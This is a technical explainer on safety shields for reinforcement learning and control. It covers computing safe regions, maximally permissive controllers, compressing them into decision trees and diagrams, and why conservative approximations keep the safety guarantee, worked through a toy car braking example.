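# Conservative approximation of safety controllers: simpler rules, fewer permitted actions, the same safety guarantee

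## What is a safety controller, and when is it permissive?

A safety controller is a rule that specifies which actions a system may take in each state, in order to keep it out of certain forbidden states for as long as it runs. Engineers add safety controllers to systems whose decision-making they cannot fully check, such as vehicles, chip designs from outside suppliers, and programs that use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In reinforcement learning, a safety controller is usually called a shield. The agent has to try actions in order to learn, and some of them may be harmful. Penalties only make harmful actions rarer, whereas a shield prevents them entirely and changes nothing else about the agent.

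Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied an early safety controller, a "supervisor" that keeps a process within legal behaviour. They reduced the question of whether such a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable behaviour within the legal behaviour. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall an anonymous reviewer writing that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the 1987 paper was accepted only by the third journal. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced the shield as a small component that corrects the output of a hardware design too complex to verify. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to learning agents. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025)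 survey later work in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

### States, actions and a car

Computing a safety controller requires a model of the world that lists the states, the actions, and every state that may follow each action in each state. Several states may follow the same action because the outcome also depends on things like wind, other drivers and worn parts, which the literature calls the environment. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, a drone flies north from a cell next to a building, and the wind may push it north-east into the wall. A shield that gives an absolute guarantee ignores the probability of this and treats a possible crash as certain.

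The last component is the safety property, a requirement that certain bad states, such as an empty tank, never occur. Some requirements also involve time, such as a valve having to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Adding a timer to the state makes breaking such a rule a bad state like any other. The state must include everything the danger depends on. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but lethal at high speed, so the state must include speed as well as position.

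A toy version of that car is small enough to work through by hand. The gap to the wall, d, is a whole number from 0 to 10, and the speed, v, is a whole number from 0 to 3, which makes 44 states. At each step the car brakes, holds or accelerates, which changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1 but never takes it outside the range 0 to 3. The gap then shrinks by the new speed, w, and the car crashes if the gap becomes negative. Braking at speed 0 or accelerating at speed 3 has the same effect as holding, but they still count as separate actions, so every state has three. The car always responds exactly as commanded, so only one state can follow each action.

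When the car is at gap 4 and speed 2, braking and holding are safe but accelerating is not. A controller can enforce this before or after the agent chooses an action. In what Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the controller gives the agent the list "brake, hold" to choose from. This requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones can. In post-posed shielding, the controller lets "brake" or "hold" through and replaces "accelerate" with one of them. This works even if the agent has finished learning and takes no account of the shield. In a variant of post-posed shielding, the agent ranks its preferred actions and the shield takes the first safe one. Both kinds of shielding require knowing which actions are safe in which states.

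### Computing the safe region

Looking one step ahead is not enough to tell whether an action is safe. At gap 2 and speed 1, accelerating brings the car to gap 0 at speed 2, which is not a crash. But on the next step, even braking as hard as possible leaves the car at speed 1, so it hits the wall. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before its sensors could detect anything abnormal.

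What the controller needs is the safe region, the set of states from which some way of acting avoids the bad states forever. Game theorists call it the winning region, because they picture the environment as an opponent who tries to force a bad state. The computation works by elimination:

1. Start with all states that are not bad.
2. Remove every state in which no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set. "Sure" means that all the states that may follow are in it.
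3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

If there are finitely many states, this process must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. In each state that remains, some action keeps the system within the remaining states whatever the environment does, so the same is true of the next state.

For the car, the first round starts with all 44 states and removes the three where even braking causes a crash. At gap 0 and speed 2, braking still moves the car forward by 1, and at gap 0 or 1 and speed 3, it moves the car forward by 2. The second round removes gap 2 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to gap 0 at speed 2, which the first round removed, and the other two actions cause an immediate crash. The third round removes nothing, so 40 states remain.

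The usual method works backwards from the bad states, which avoids rescanning every state in every round. It removes the actions that can lead to a bad or already removed state. When a state has no actions left, the method removes that state too and moves on to its predecessors. It removes each action from a given state at most once, and Könighofer and colleagues give the running time as linear in the size of the model's graph.

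The car also has a shortcut through its stopping distance. If an action results in speed w, the car covers w units in this step. If it brakes at every step from then on, it covers w − 1, then w − 2, and so on down to 1. The total is

w + (w − 1) + … + 1 = w(w + 1)/2.

The car can stop in time if the gap is at least that large. With a smaller gap, even the hardest braking fails, and any other course covers more ground. So an action is safe exactly when d ≥ w(w + 1)/2, which means a gap of at least 0, 1, 3 or 6 for a new speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3. The table defines a controller by listing the smallest gap at which each action is safe.

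| Speed now | Brake | Hold | Accelerate | Safe states | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 23 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 18 |

A permitted pair is a state together with an action that the controller allows there. The 40 safe states have 120 state-action pairs, of which 102 are safe. The controller cannot guarantee safety from the four states outside the safe region, so the car must not start in any of them. The whole controller fits in a few lines, which is seldom true of the exact controller for a real machine.

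When an action can lead to several states, the elimination works the same way but the margins grow. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield blocks opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, and the shield must allow for that case however rare it is.

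### The most that safety allows

Safety is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A controller that permits the car only to brake is safe. It has 40 permitted pairs, one for each safe state, and the car gets near the wall only if it was already moving. Bloem and colleagues give a similar example of a traffic light that must never show green to both roads and must show red to both when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that kept every light red would satisfy both rules, so they also require minimum interference, which means the shield changes the output only when it has to. Wonham and colleagues describe the same concern in supervisory control, where disabling everything that can be disabled often gives a trivial solution.

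The solution is to choose the safe controller that leaves the most freedom. A safe controller is maximally permissive if it permits every action that any safe controller permits. A safe controller must also be non-blocking, which means it leaves at least one permitted action in every state the system can reach. Otherwise, a controller that permitted nothing would count as safe.

For absolute safety, there is exactly one safe controller that permits, in each state, every action that any safe controller permits there. If a safe controller permits an action in a safe state, every state that may follow must also be safe. Otherwise the environment could force a bad state from it, and the controller would not be safe. Two safe controllers can therefore be merged by permitting whatever either of them permits, even if each permits something the other forbids. However the agent mixes their permitted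 actions, it moves only from one safe state to another, and no safe state is bad, so the merged controller is also safe. Merging all safe controllers in this way gives a safe controller that contains every one of them. It is unique because two such controllers would have to contain each other and so be the same.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, state as a lemma that the most permissive shield is unique and is the union of all shields. Once the safe region is known, this shield can be defined by a simple rule. In each safe state, it permits exactly the actions after which every possible next state is in the safe region. The rule needs no memory of how the system reached its current state, as Cano Córdoba (2025) notes in a summary of the classical results in *Towards Responsible AI*. The maximally permissive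 controller is also called the exact controller, because it permits every safe action and no others. For the car, it is the table above, with all 102 pairs.

The exact controller blocks only actions that an agent could not safely take. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state. The policies that use only permitted actions form the largest set of policies that stay safe at all times from every safe starting state. A policy that gives any other action even a small probability in some safe state is not in this set.

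The merging argument depends on the kind of requirement and on what the controller can see. Suppose a delivery robot must eventually reach a depot. Any rule that lets it wait a fixed number of minutes and then go is acceptable, but the union of all such rules lets it wait forever. In *Permissive strategies*, Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) studied parity games, a wider class in which the winner can depend on what happens infinitely often. They say that such a game may have no winning strategy that includes the behaviours of all the others.

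Hidden information causes a different failure. Suppose a car takes one branch of a fork, and its controller cannot tell afterwards which one. Driving fast is fatal on the left branch, and driving slowly is fatal on the right. "Go left, then drive slowly" is a safe rule, and so is "go right, then drive fast", but their union permits going left and driving fast. Wonham and colleagues report that a unique maximally permissive solution need not exist under partial observation, because the union of two acceptable solutions may not be acceptable. Merging can also fail when safety is only probable, because the small risks each controller allows may add up.

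### What the guarantee rests on

Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the world model. They add that if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it. For example, a shield that keeps a vehicle out of every state marked "collision" can still let it hit an obstacle that the camera fails to recognise.

Alshiekh and colleagues require only that the model include everything the real environment can do, and it may include more. Their proof of minimum interference shows that for every action the shield disables, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with what the agent has seen so far, in which the action would carry a real chance of a violation. That environment may not be the actual one, so an exact controller for a crude model can forbid actions that would have been harmless in reality.

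Suppose the road is wet, and the car may slide one unit further than its speed at any step in which it is moving. The controller in the table was computed without sliding. At gap 3 and speed 1 it permits the car to accelerate, which would bring the car to gap 1 and speed 2 on a dry road. If the car slides, it ends up at gap 0 and speed 2, one of the four states that the elimination removed, and will crash at the next step whatever it does. When the model includes sliding, the smallest safe gap for any new speed w above 0 is (w + 1) + w + … + 2. For new speeds of 1, 2 and 3, the smallest safe gaps therefore rise from 1, 3 and 6 to 2, 5 and 9. The guarantee then holds on wet roads as well as dry ones, but the number of permitted pairs falls from 102 to 84.

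## Why simplify an exact controller, and how far can it shrink without loss?

The exact controller for the toy car fits in a table of four rows. For a real machine, the tools that compute controllers usually list every state separately, and the list can be very long. In *Algebraically explainable controllers*, Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger (2023) study a cruise control that must keep a car from hitting the vehicle in front. The exact controller for this system covers 320,523 states and fills a file of over 400 MiB. Researchers want smaller controllers because they should use less memory, run faster, and be easier to understand and certify, though the evidence for these reasons is uneven.

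### Which reasons have evidence behind them

Saving memory is the best-supported reason to simplify a controller, and most of the evidence comes from aviation. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) puts the tables at over 2 GB, too large for older avionics. Thinning out the table had already cut it by a factor of 180, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) offers an exact alternative, comparing about 94 MB of table per action with compiled programs of 1.8 to 2.8 MB that give the same advice. These figures concern control tables in general and not shields, because ACAS Xu recommends one manoeuvre rather than permitting a set of them.

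Small chips have little memory. For example, the controllers in *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) ran on a microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory. The 400 MiB cruise-control file is more than ten thousand times that size, but most of it is formatting. Storing three bits per state, one for each action, would take about 120 kB, as long as the program can work out a state's place in the list from its values. That is still almost four times the chip's working memory.

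Speed is a weak reason to simplify a controller. A program can read a table entry in one step, but it has to work through a tree test by test, and the tree in *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) takes slightly longer to run than the controller it replaces. A controller can also take up little memory and still be hard to check. Neural networks that approximate the ACAS Xu tables need only about 3 MB and run faster than the tables, but they are so complex that the 2020 paper on verifying them could not cite a proof that they prevent every collision.

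One reason to simplify a controller is that people can then read it to find mistakes in the world model, on which the shield's guarantee depends. In an earlier version of the cruise-control model, a new car could appear at the edge of the sensor's range at any speed, even driving backwards, so the exact controller slowed down when the vehicle in front was almost out of range. Jüngermann and colleagues corrected the model. A person could spot such a rule in a short controller, but hardly in a table of 295,615 states. This example is plausible, but it doesn't measure how well people understand controllers of different sizes.

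Easier certification is mostly an expected benefit of simplifying a controller. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, argue that engineers are unlikely to accept a controller they cannot understand, because they have to maintain it and defend it to certifiers. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, add that the law may come to require explanations. Both papers present these points as motivation, not as findings.

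### Why permissive controllers are hard to compress

The usual compact form is a decision tree, which applies yes-or-no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf containing the permitted actions. The tool described in *dtControl* (2020) turns a table into such a tree and prints it as nested if-else statements in C code, which a small chip can run.

In an exact tree, all the states that reach a leaf must have the same permitted set, so two neighbouring states whose sets differ in a single action need different leaves. With k actions there are 2^k − 1 possible non-empty sets, which is 7 for three actions and 1,023 for ten. Jüngermann and colleagues derive a lower bound of 2u − 1 nodes for a controller with u different sets, because the tree needs at least one leaf for each set and a tree with n leaves has n − 1 tests.

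A controller can be much smaller if it keeps only one action per state. The exact decision tree for cruise control has 869 nodes when each test compares one variable with a constant, but a tree that keeps one action per state needs only 3. This smaller tree makes the car brake until it reaches its lowest speed, which is safe but useless for driving.

The toy car's exact controller uses only three sets: "brake", "brake or hold", and all three actions. With tests on the gap d or the speed v, this tree represents it:

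- If d ≥ 6, permit all three actions.
- Otherwise, at speed 0, permit all three if d ≥ 1, and brake or hold if d = 0.
- At speed 1, permit all three if d ≥ 3, brake or hold if d is 1 or 2, and only braking if d = 0.
- At speed 2, permit brake or hold if d ≥ 3, and otherwise only braking.
- At speed 3, permit only braking.

The tree therefore has nine leaves and eight tests, or 17 nodes. Its output is arbitrary in the four unsafe states, which the car never enters.

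No smaller tree of this kind is exact. Each leaf covers a rectangle in the grid of gaps and speeds. The controller permits all three actions starting at gap 1 for speed 0, gap 3 for speed 1 and gap 6 for speed 2. Any rectangle that contains two of these three states also contains a state with a different set of permitted actions. For example, a rectangle that contains the first two also contains gap 1 at speed 1. The set of all three actions therefore needs at least three leaves. The same argument applies to the other two sets, so an exact tree needs at least nine leaves.

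Nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest tree for large controllers. Zantema and Bodlaender (1999), in *Finding small equivalent decision trees is hard*, proved that finding the smallest tree equivalent to a given one is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for all problems in the large class NP, many of which have no known fast method. Deciding whether a tree of a given size exists for a given table is NP-complete, which means that it is just as hard, but anyone can quickly check a proposed tree.

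Even finding a nearly smallest tree is hard in the worst case. Sieling (2002), in *Minimization of Decision Trees is Hard to Approximate*, proved that no fast method can always stay within any constant factor of the smallest size, unless P = NP. Sieling first showed that fast methods cannot come arbitrarily close to the smallest size, then extended this to any constant factor by stacking independent copies of a tree. Stacking r copies raises the tree's size to the r-th power, so a method that was always within a factor of 2 on ten stacked copies would be within about 7% on one.

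Approximation can remain hard even though a controller's tree has to be right only on the states that can occur. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) shows this hardness for trees that must be correct only on a small set of inputs, and *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the result to every constant factor.

Practical tools therefore build trees greedily. They pick the test that best separates the sets, split the states accordingly, and repeat on each half until every leaf is uniform. A common measure of separation is entropy, which is low when one set dominates a group of states. The resulting tree is exact but may be much larger than necessary. More exhaustive search does not scale well. When Kinská and colleagues ran dtPaynt, a tool that looks for trees of minimal depth, on 38 benchmarks, it ran out of time on most of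 them.

### Merging neighbouring cells into boxes

Controllers for continuous systems are easier to compress because they often permit the same actions in neighbouring states. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides the state space into a grid of small cells and computes the set of permitted actions for each. Its CAAP algorithm then merges neighbouring cells that have the same set into larger boxes, without changing what the controller permits in any state.

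CAAP picks a cell that no finished box covers yet and tries to extend it by one step in a randomly chosen direction, such as towards higher speeds. The extension must meet three conditions:

1. All cells in the new box have the same permitted set.
2. The box does not overlap any finished box.
3. The box does not cut up an existing region so that what remains is no longer a box.

If an extension breaks a condition and a simple repair fails, CAAP undoes the extension and stops extending in that direction. When no direction is left, it finalizes the box and starts another elsewhere. The condition about cutting up regions matters only when the input already contains boxes larger than one cell, as it does when CAAP runs again on its own output.

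On the toy car, CAAP groups the 44 states into 11 boxes. Nine contain safe states. The other two contain the four unsafe states, which get boxes because CAAP treats "nothing permitted" like any other set of permitted actions. The boxes convert into a tree with 21 nodes, four more than the tree above.

Brorholt and colleagues tested CAAP on four models: a ball that a player must keep bouncing, a circuit that raises a voltage, a walker who must cover a distance before time runs out, and a water tank.

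| Model | Cells | Boxes | Cells per box | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 481 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 240 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 667 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 7 | 0.1 s |

Half of the bouncing-ball cells describe a ball that has already stopped. These cells permit no actions and are easy to merge, but the other 715,000 still merge into fewer than 3,000 boxes. A finer grid has more cells away from any boundary, so part of a large reduction comes from merging cells that a coarser grid would not have separated.

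A list of boxes is slow to search, so Brorholt and colleagues convert it back into a tree. The first test of a tree splits the whole space and may cut through boxes that CAAP had merged, which adds some leaves. CAAP does not guarantee the fewest boxes, because it never changes a box once it has finished it. Running CAAP again on the new tree can shrink it further, but most of the reduction comes from the first run.

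### Sharing parts of a tree

A decision tree often contains the same group of tests in several places. For example, if a heating controller makes a separate decision for each of two rooms, the tree must repeat all the tests for the second room under every outcome of the tests for the first. A decision diagram stores the repeated tests once and lets several branches lead to them.

Engineers have long used binary decision diagrams for this, but the standard kind tests single bits. Checking whether a temperature is at most 19 then takes at least five bit tests, which are hard for a person to read. Chakraborty and colleagues introduce predicate decision diagrams, which share branches but keep readable tests such as "temperature ≤ 19". They build one in five steps:

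1. Learn an exact decision tree and collect its tests.
2. Put the tests in a fixed order that every branch must follow, and merge identical parts.
3. Swap neighbouring tests in the order wherever this makes the diagram smaller.
4. Remove impossible branches, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20.
5. Simplify further by allowing any answer for states outside the controller's table.

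The diagram gives the same answer as the original controller in every state the controller covers. The fixed order makes merging possible but can add tests to a branch. In one benchmark, a tree with 85,685 tests was converted into a first diagram with 1,304,402, which later steps reduced to 72,192.

Across 25 controllers, the final diagrams have a geometric average of 16% fewer tests than the trees. Much of this saving comes from one heating controller, 10rooms, which falls from 8,648 tests to 344. Without it, the average saving is about 4%. Only six of the 25 controllers are permissive. Of these, 10rooms and a traffic controller shrink a lot, with the traffic controller falling from 6,286 tests to 2,350, while the other four stay almost the same. Sharing removes tests when a controller makes the same decision in many contexts. In the toy car's tree, it only merges the nine leaves into three,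 because any two tests that lead to the same pair of results compare the gap with different numbers.

### Showing one part at a time

A person who wants to know why a shield blocked an action does not need to see the whole controller, so *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) splits the explanation into levels. A top tree sorts states into four classes by risk: "safe", where the shield permits every action; "critical", where it permits only some; "dangerous", where every action carries too much risk; and "unsafe", where the violation has already happened. For a leaf of critical or dangerous states, a local tree shows which actions the shield permits. If the user asks why an action is blocked, a further tree shows how it could lead to a violation even if the system acted as safely as possible afterwards.

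The top tree classifies every state correctly, so the simplification loses nothing. The sizes below are for a car on a highway and an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. The "Local tree" figures are average numbers of nodes.

| Scenario | Table entries | Single tree | Top tree | Local tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
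| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

In the largest case, most of the reduction comes from replacing the table's 232,216 entries with a tree of 555 nodes. The levels then reduce what a user sees at once to about 102 nodes, counting the top tree and an average local tree. In three of the six scenarios, those two trees together are slightly larger than the single tree, so the levels help only when the single tree is already large. The average can also be misleading, since in the two-lane case with changing speed, one local tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

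Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes in a tree and leave a user study to future work. Their results show that the trees are smaller, but not that people understand them better or make fewer mistakes with them.

### Simplicity depends on the tests

All these sizes depend on which tests the tree may use. The toy car needs 17 nodes if each test compares d or v with a number. But its safety rule is the stopping-distance formula, d ≥ w(w + 1)/2 for a new speed w, so checking each action against that formula can replace the whole tree. If the leaves must hold sets of actions, two tests are enough. The tree permits all actions if accelerating satisfies the formula, holding and braking if only those two satisfy it, and only braking otherwise. This tree has 5 nodes, the fewest possible for three different sets.

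The cruise control's decision tree also shrinks when its tests can be more expressive. Jüngermann and colleagues report 869 nodes for an exact tree with single-variable tests, 369 when tests may also compare weighted sums of variables with a constant, and 11 with quadratic tests, which may include squares and products. One of the quadratic tests contains 0.25 times the square of the car's speed, which is the car's stopping distance when it brakes at 2 units per step. The tree is small because quadratic tests can represent this braking curve directly, while a single-variable tree has to approximate it with many steps.

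An earlier student project found an 11-node tree by hand, but Jüngermann and colleagues find theirs automatically. They add the squares and products of the variables to each state's description, then use a support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of data points, to find a weighted sum that separates the states with one permitted set of actions from the rest. Finally, they drop unnecessary terms and round the numbers, checking after each change that every state keeps its correct set.

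Changing the variables can have a similar effect. Brorholt and colleagues describe the bouncing ball by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed. A grid of 1,300 cells is then enough for a working shield, which CAAP reduces to 79 boxes, compared with 2,972 for height and speed. The two shields come from different grids and might not permit exactly the same actions, so the new variables provide a better starting point rather than compress the same controller.

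Allowing richer tests can make the node count meaningless. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) points out that if a tree may use any test, a single test can compute any yes-or-no function. The complexity then moves from the tree into the test. For 10rooms, quadratic tests reduce an exact tree from 17,297 nodes to 49, the fewest possible, but some tests have up to 35 terms, and Jüngermann and colleagues do not consider the result particularly explainable. A tree with more nodes and shorter tests may be easier to read, which is why Kinská and colleagues warn against judging trees by size alone.

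### Where lossless compression runs out

Some exact controllers are large whatever tests they use. In the benchmarks of Jüngermann and colleagues, a helicopter controller uses 238 different sets of permitted actions, so any exact tree needs at least 475 nodes. For a truck with a trailer, the minimum is 1,839 nodes. Sharing can remove repeated tests and levels can hide part of the tree, but a complete exact description must still contain all of these sets.

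The trees are usually far larger than the minimum. The smallest tree found for the truck has 338,283 nodes for 1,386,211 states, and the searches with richer tests did not finish within three hours. An aircraft controller with 2,135,056 states has so few different sets of permitted actions that 31 nodes might be enough, but the smallest tree found has 602,335. Nobody knows whether short tests exist that would separate these sets.

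An irregular environment can also make the safety boundary irregular. Rieder and colleagues generated frozen lakes where an agent must avoid holes. When holes covered about 4% of the lake, the decision trees stayed small even on large lakes. At about 20%, nearby holes interacted, and the trees grew.

An exact tree has to represent every such irregularity, even if it affects only one action in one state. For the toy car, a tree with single-variable tests needs at least 17 nodes to permit exactly the 102 safe pairs. A smaller one must forbid some of those pairs or permit an unsafe action.

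## Why does blocking more actions keep the guarantee, and when does it not?

A conservative approximation of a controller may forbid safe actions but never permits an unsafe one, because an unsafe action may crash the toy car. When the simplified controller forbids a safe action, the car stays safe as long as it has another safe action to take.

### The subset lemma

Suppose a controller C is safe, and in each state a second controller C′ permits only actions that C also permits. If C′ is non-blocking, then C′ is safe from the same starting states.

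The proof compares runs. A run is a sequence of states and actions in which the controller permits each action and the environment picks one of the states that may follow. Every run under C′ is also a run under C, by induction on its length:

1. Before the first action, the run consists only of the starting state, which is the same for both controllers.
2. Suppose the first n steps of a run under C′ are also possible under C. Whatever action C′ permits next, C permits too. The states that may follow depend on the action and not on the controller, so the first n + 1 steps are also possible under C.

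Brorholt and colleagues prove the central step by observing that removing transitions from a system cannot create new runs. Every run under C′ is therefore also a run under C, and since no run under C reaches a bad state, no run under C′ does either. Because C′ is non-blocking, its runs can always continue.

The converse also holds in every state the system can reach. The exact controller permits every action that any safe controller permits in those states, so any safe simplified controller is a conservative approximation there.

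For the car, the rule "free choice when d is at least 6, otherwise brake" is a tree with 3 nodes. At a gap of 6 or more, every action is safe, because even a new speed of 3 needs a gap of only 6. Braking is safe in every safe state. The rule permits 80 of the 102 safe state-action pairs. It is safe because it permits no unsafe pairs and always leaves at least one action. Checking this takes one comparison per state, without simulating the car or recomputing the safe region.

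The lemma is about guarantees that rule out violations entirely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) points out that the standard shields that only try to limit the probability of a violation do not guarantee that limit, even before more actions are blocked.

### Outside the safe region

The exact controller permits nothing in the car's four unsafe states, but the 3-node rule permits braking there. This does not break the guarantee, because a run that starts in the safe region never leaves it, so the controller never has to choose an action outside it. Bernet and colleagues' definitions for comparing two strategies likewise count only the behaviour from positions where the strategy wins.

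The tree can be simpler because its output in the four unsafe states can be anything. These states all have gaps below 6, so the tree can put them in the same leaf as their neighbours. It would need more tests if it had to permit nothing in them.

The controller's answer matters if the system is outside the safe region, either because it started there or because the model was wrong. At gap 2 and speed 3, the car will crash whatever it does, but braking reduces its speed at impact from 3 to 1. Braking is therefore a better answer than an arbitrary one, and here it adds no nodes.

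Some shields stop blocking actions when the environment departs from the model. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment ever does something the model rules out, the shield enters a state that counts as winning and permits every action from then on. This is logically consistent, since the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. But it removes all protection just when the model has proved wrong, so a designer may prefer a cautious default.

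### When no action is left

A controller that permits no action in some state still permits only a subset of the safe actions. The lemma excludes such a controller by requiring it to be non-blocking. A car moving at speed 3 keeps moving when its controller permits no action, even though in the formal model the run ends without reaching a bad state.

The shields in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) forbid every action whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit, which may leave no permitted action. The paper calls a state where this happens "stuck" and distinguishes it from both safe and unsafe states. It proves a bound on the risk only for systems that never get stuck. It suggests that a system that can abort or hand over to a person should do so when it gets stuck, and that designers should measure how often it gets stuck before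 deployment. This fallback works for an aircraft taxiing slowly, but not for a system that has no safe way to stop.

The alternative is to repair the controller by treating the empty state as unsafe and running the backwards elimination again, which is how Cano and colleagues handle a state that loses its last action. This can remove actions from other states too. Suppose a simplification removes both safe actions, braking and holding, at gap 3 and speed 2. At gap 5 and speed 3, the car's only safe action is braking, which brings it to the state that was just emptied, so it now has no safe action there either. The controller must then also forbid the three actions that lead from gap 8 to gap 5 at speed 3. In total, emptying one state removes two states and eight permitted pairs. Leaving the car one of its two actions at gap 3 would have removed only one pair.

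### Combining two safe controllers

Two controllers can each be non-blocking while their intersection is not. Suppose one controller permits only braking. Another permits only holding and accelerating at gaps of 6 or more, and only braking at smaller gaps. Both satisfy the lemma, so both are safe. But they have no action in common at gaps of 6 or more, so their intersection permits no action there.

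The problem arises in practice when a shield has to enforce several requirements at once. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, study a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Its shield covers a small square around the robot, which their coarsest grid divides into 400 positions. Any combination of these may contain obstacles, so preparing a shield for every combination would mean computing 2^400 of them. Instead, they compute one exact controller for each position in advance. At each step, they combine the controllers for the obstacles in view:

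1. In each state, keep only the actions that all these controllers permit.
2. Remove states with no action left, together with the actions that may lead to them, and repeat until every remaining state has an action.

In their small example, the intersection of two controllers blocks in one state, and the second step removes that state. They prove that a non-blocking controller satisfies both requirements exactly when it permits only actions in the intersection, so the repaired intersection is the exact controller for the combined requirement. In their tests, preparation took minutes. Combining the controllers then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new controller each time.

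The shield also changes at every step, so each action has to lead to a state that the next shield covers. Otherwise the robot could end up with no permitted action, even though each shield is non-blocking on its own. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything beyond the visible square as an obstacle, so the space that becomes visible when the robot moves is never less safe than the previous shield assumed.

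The proof that nothing is lost holds only if the separate controllers are exact. If they are conservative approximations, the repaired intersection is still safe but can be much smaller than necessary. In the example of the two car controllers, the repair removes all 20 states with gaps of 6 or more and leaves the 20 safe states closer to the wall, where the car may only brake. The car would have to start close to the wall, although it has the most safe actions on the open road. Simplifying controllers before combining them can therefore lose far more than simplifying the combined controller afterwards.

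Controllers are easier to combine when they restrict different actions. Brorholt and colleagues shield a column of ten cars, in which nine agents follow a lead car that drives freely. Each agent's shield restricts only that car's acceleration, so no shield can remove another car's last permitted action. A car in the middle cannot guarantee its own safety, because the car behind might hit it. They therefore compute its shield on the assumption that the car behind already has a shield that prevents this. The proof works from the back of the column to the front, so no two guarantees depend on each other, and the subset lemma ensures adding a shield never breaks an earlier guarantee. Computing a shield that covers the full requirement for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the other cars can reuse it. A single shield for a column of just three cars was less than 3% complete after 12 hours.

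### Fewer states are not the same as fewer actions

Another cautious approach is to shrink the set of states the system may enter. For example, the car could follow the rule "stay where d is at least 4". All 28 states with a gap of at least 4 are safe, so the rule looks like a stricter version of the exact controller.

But at gap 4 and speed 3, even braking brings the car to gap 2, which the rule forbids. Holding or accelerating would bring it closer still, so the rule permits no move, even though the car could have stopped safely. The same happens at gap 4 and speed 2, and at gap 5 and speed 3.

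From every state in the safe region, some action is sure to keep the system inside the region. Control theorists call such a set controlled invariant. This smaller set is not controlled invariant. A part of the safe region can lack this property because it may leave out states the system needs to pass through while slowing down.

Running the elimination again inside the smaller set restores the guarantee. The first round removes the three states above. The second removes gap 6 at speed 3, from which braking leads to gap 4 at speed 2. The other 24 states form a controlled invariant set with 54 permitted pairs. The result is the exact controller for a wall four units closer.

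The rule "free choice when d is at least 6, otherwise brake" also defines a smaller set of states, but only to decide which actions to permit. It needs no repair because the car may leave the set, and the rule still permits braking when it does.

### Reaching a goal and doing well

The lemma guarantees safety but not liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Suppose the car should end up parked against the wall. Under the exact controller, a car at rest at gap 5 can accelerate to speed 1, roll forward and stop at gap 0. Under the 3-node rule, it may only brake, so it stays at gap 5 forever. The rule is safe and non-blocking, but the car cannot reach its goal. In tests by Corsi and colleagues, the robots never hit anything but sometimes could not make progress.

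Part of the confusion comes from the word "non-blocking", which here means only that some action is always permitted. The term has a stronger meaning in supervisory control, where Masopust defines a system as non-blocking if every sequence of events can be extended to one that completes a task. A parked car that can only brake meets the weaker definition because it always has a permitted action, but it fails the stronger one because it never completes its task.

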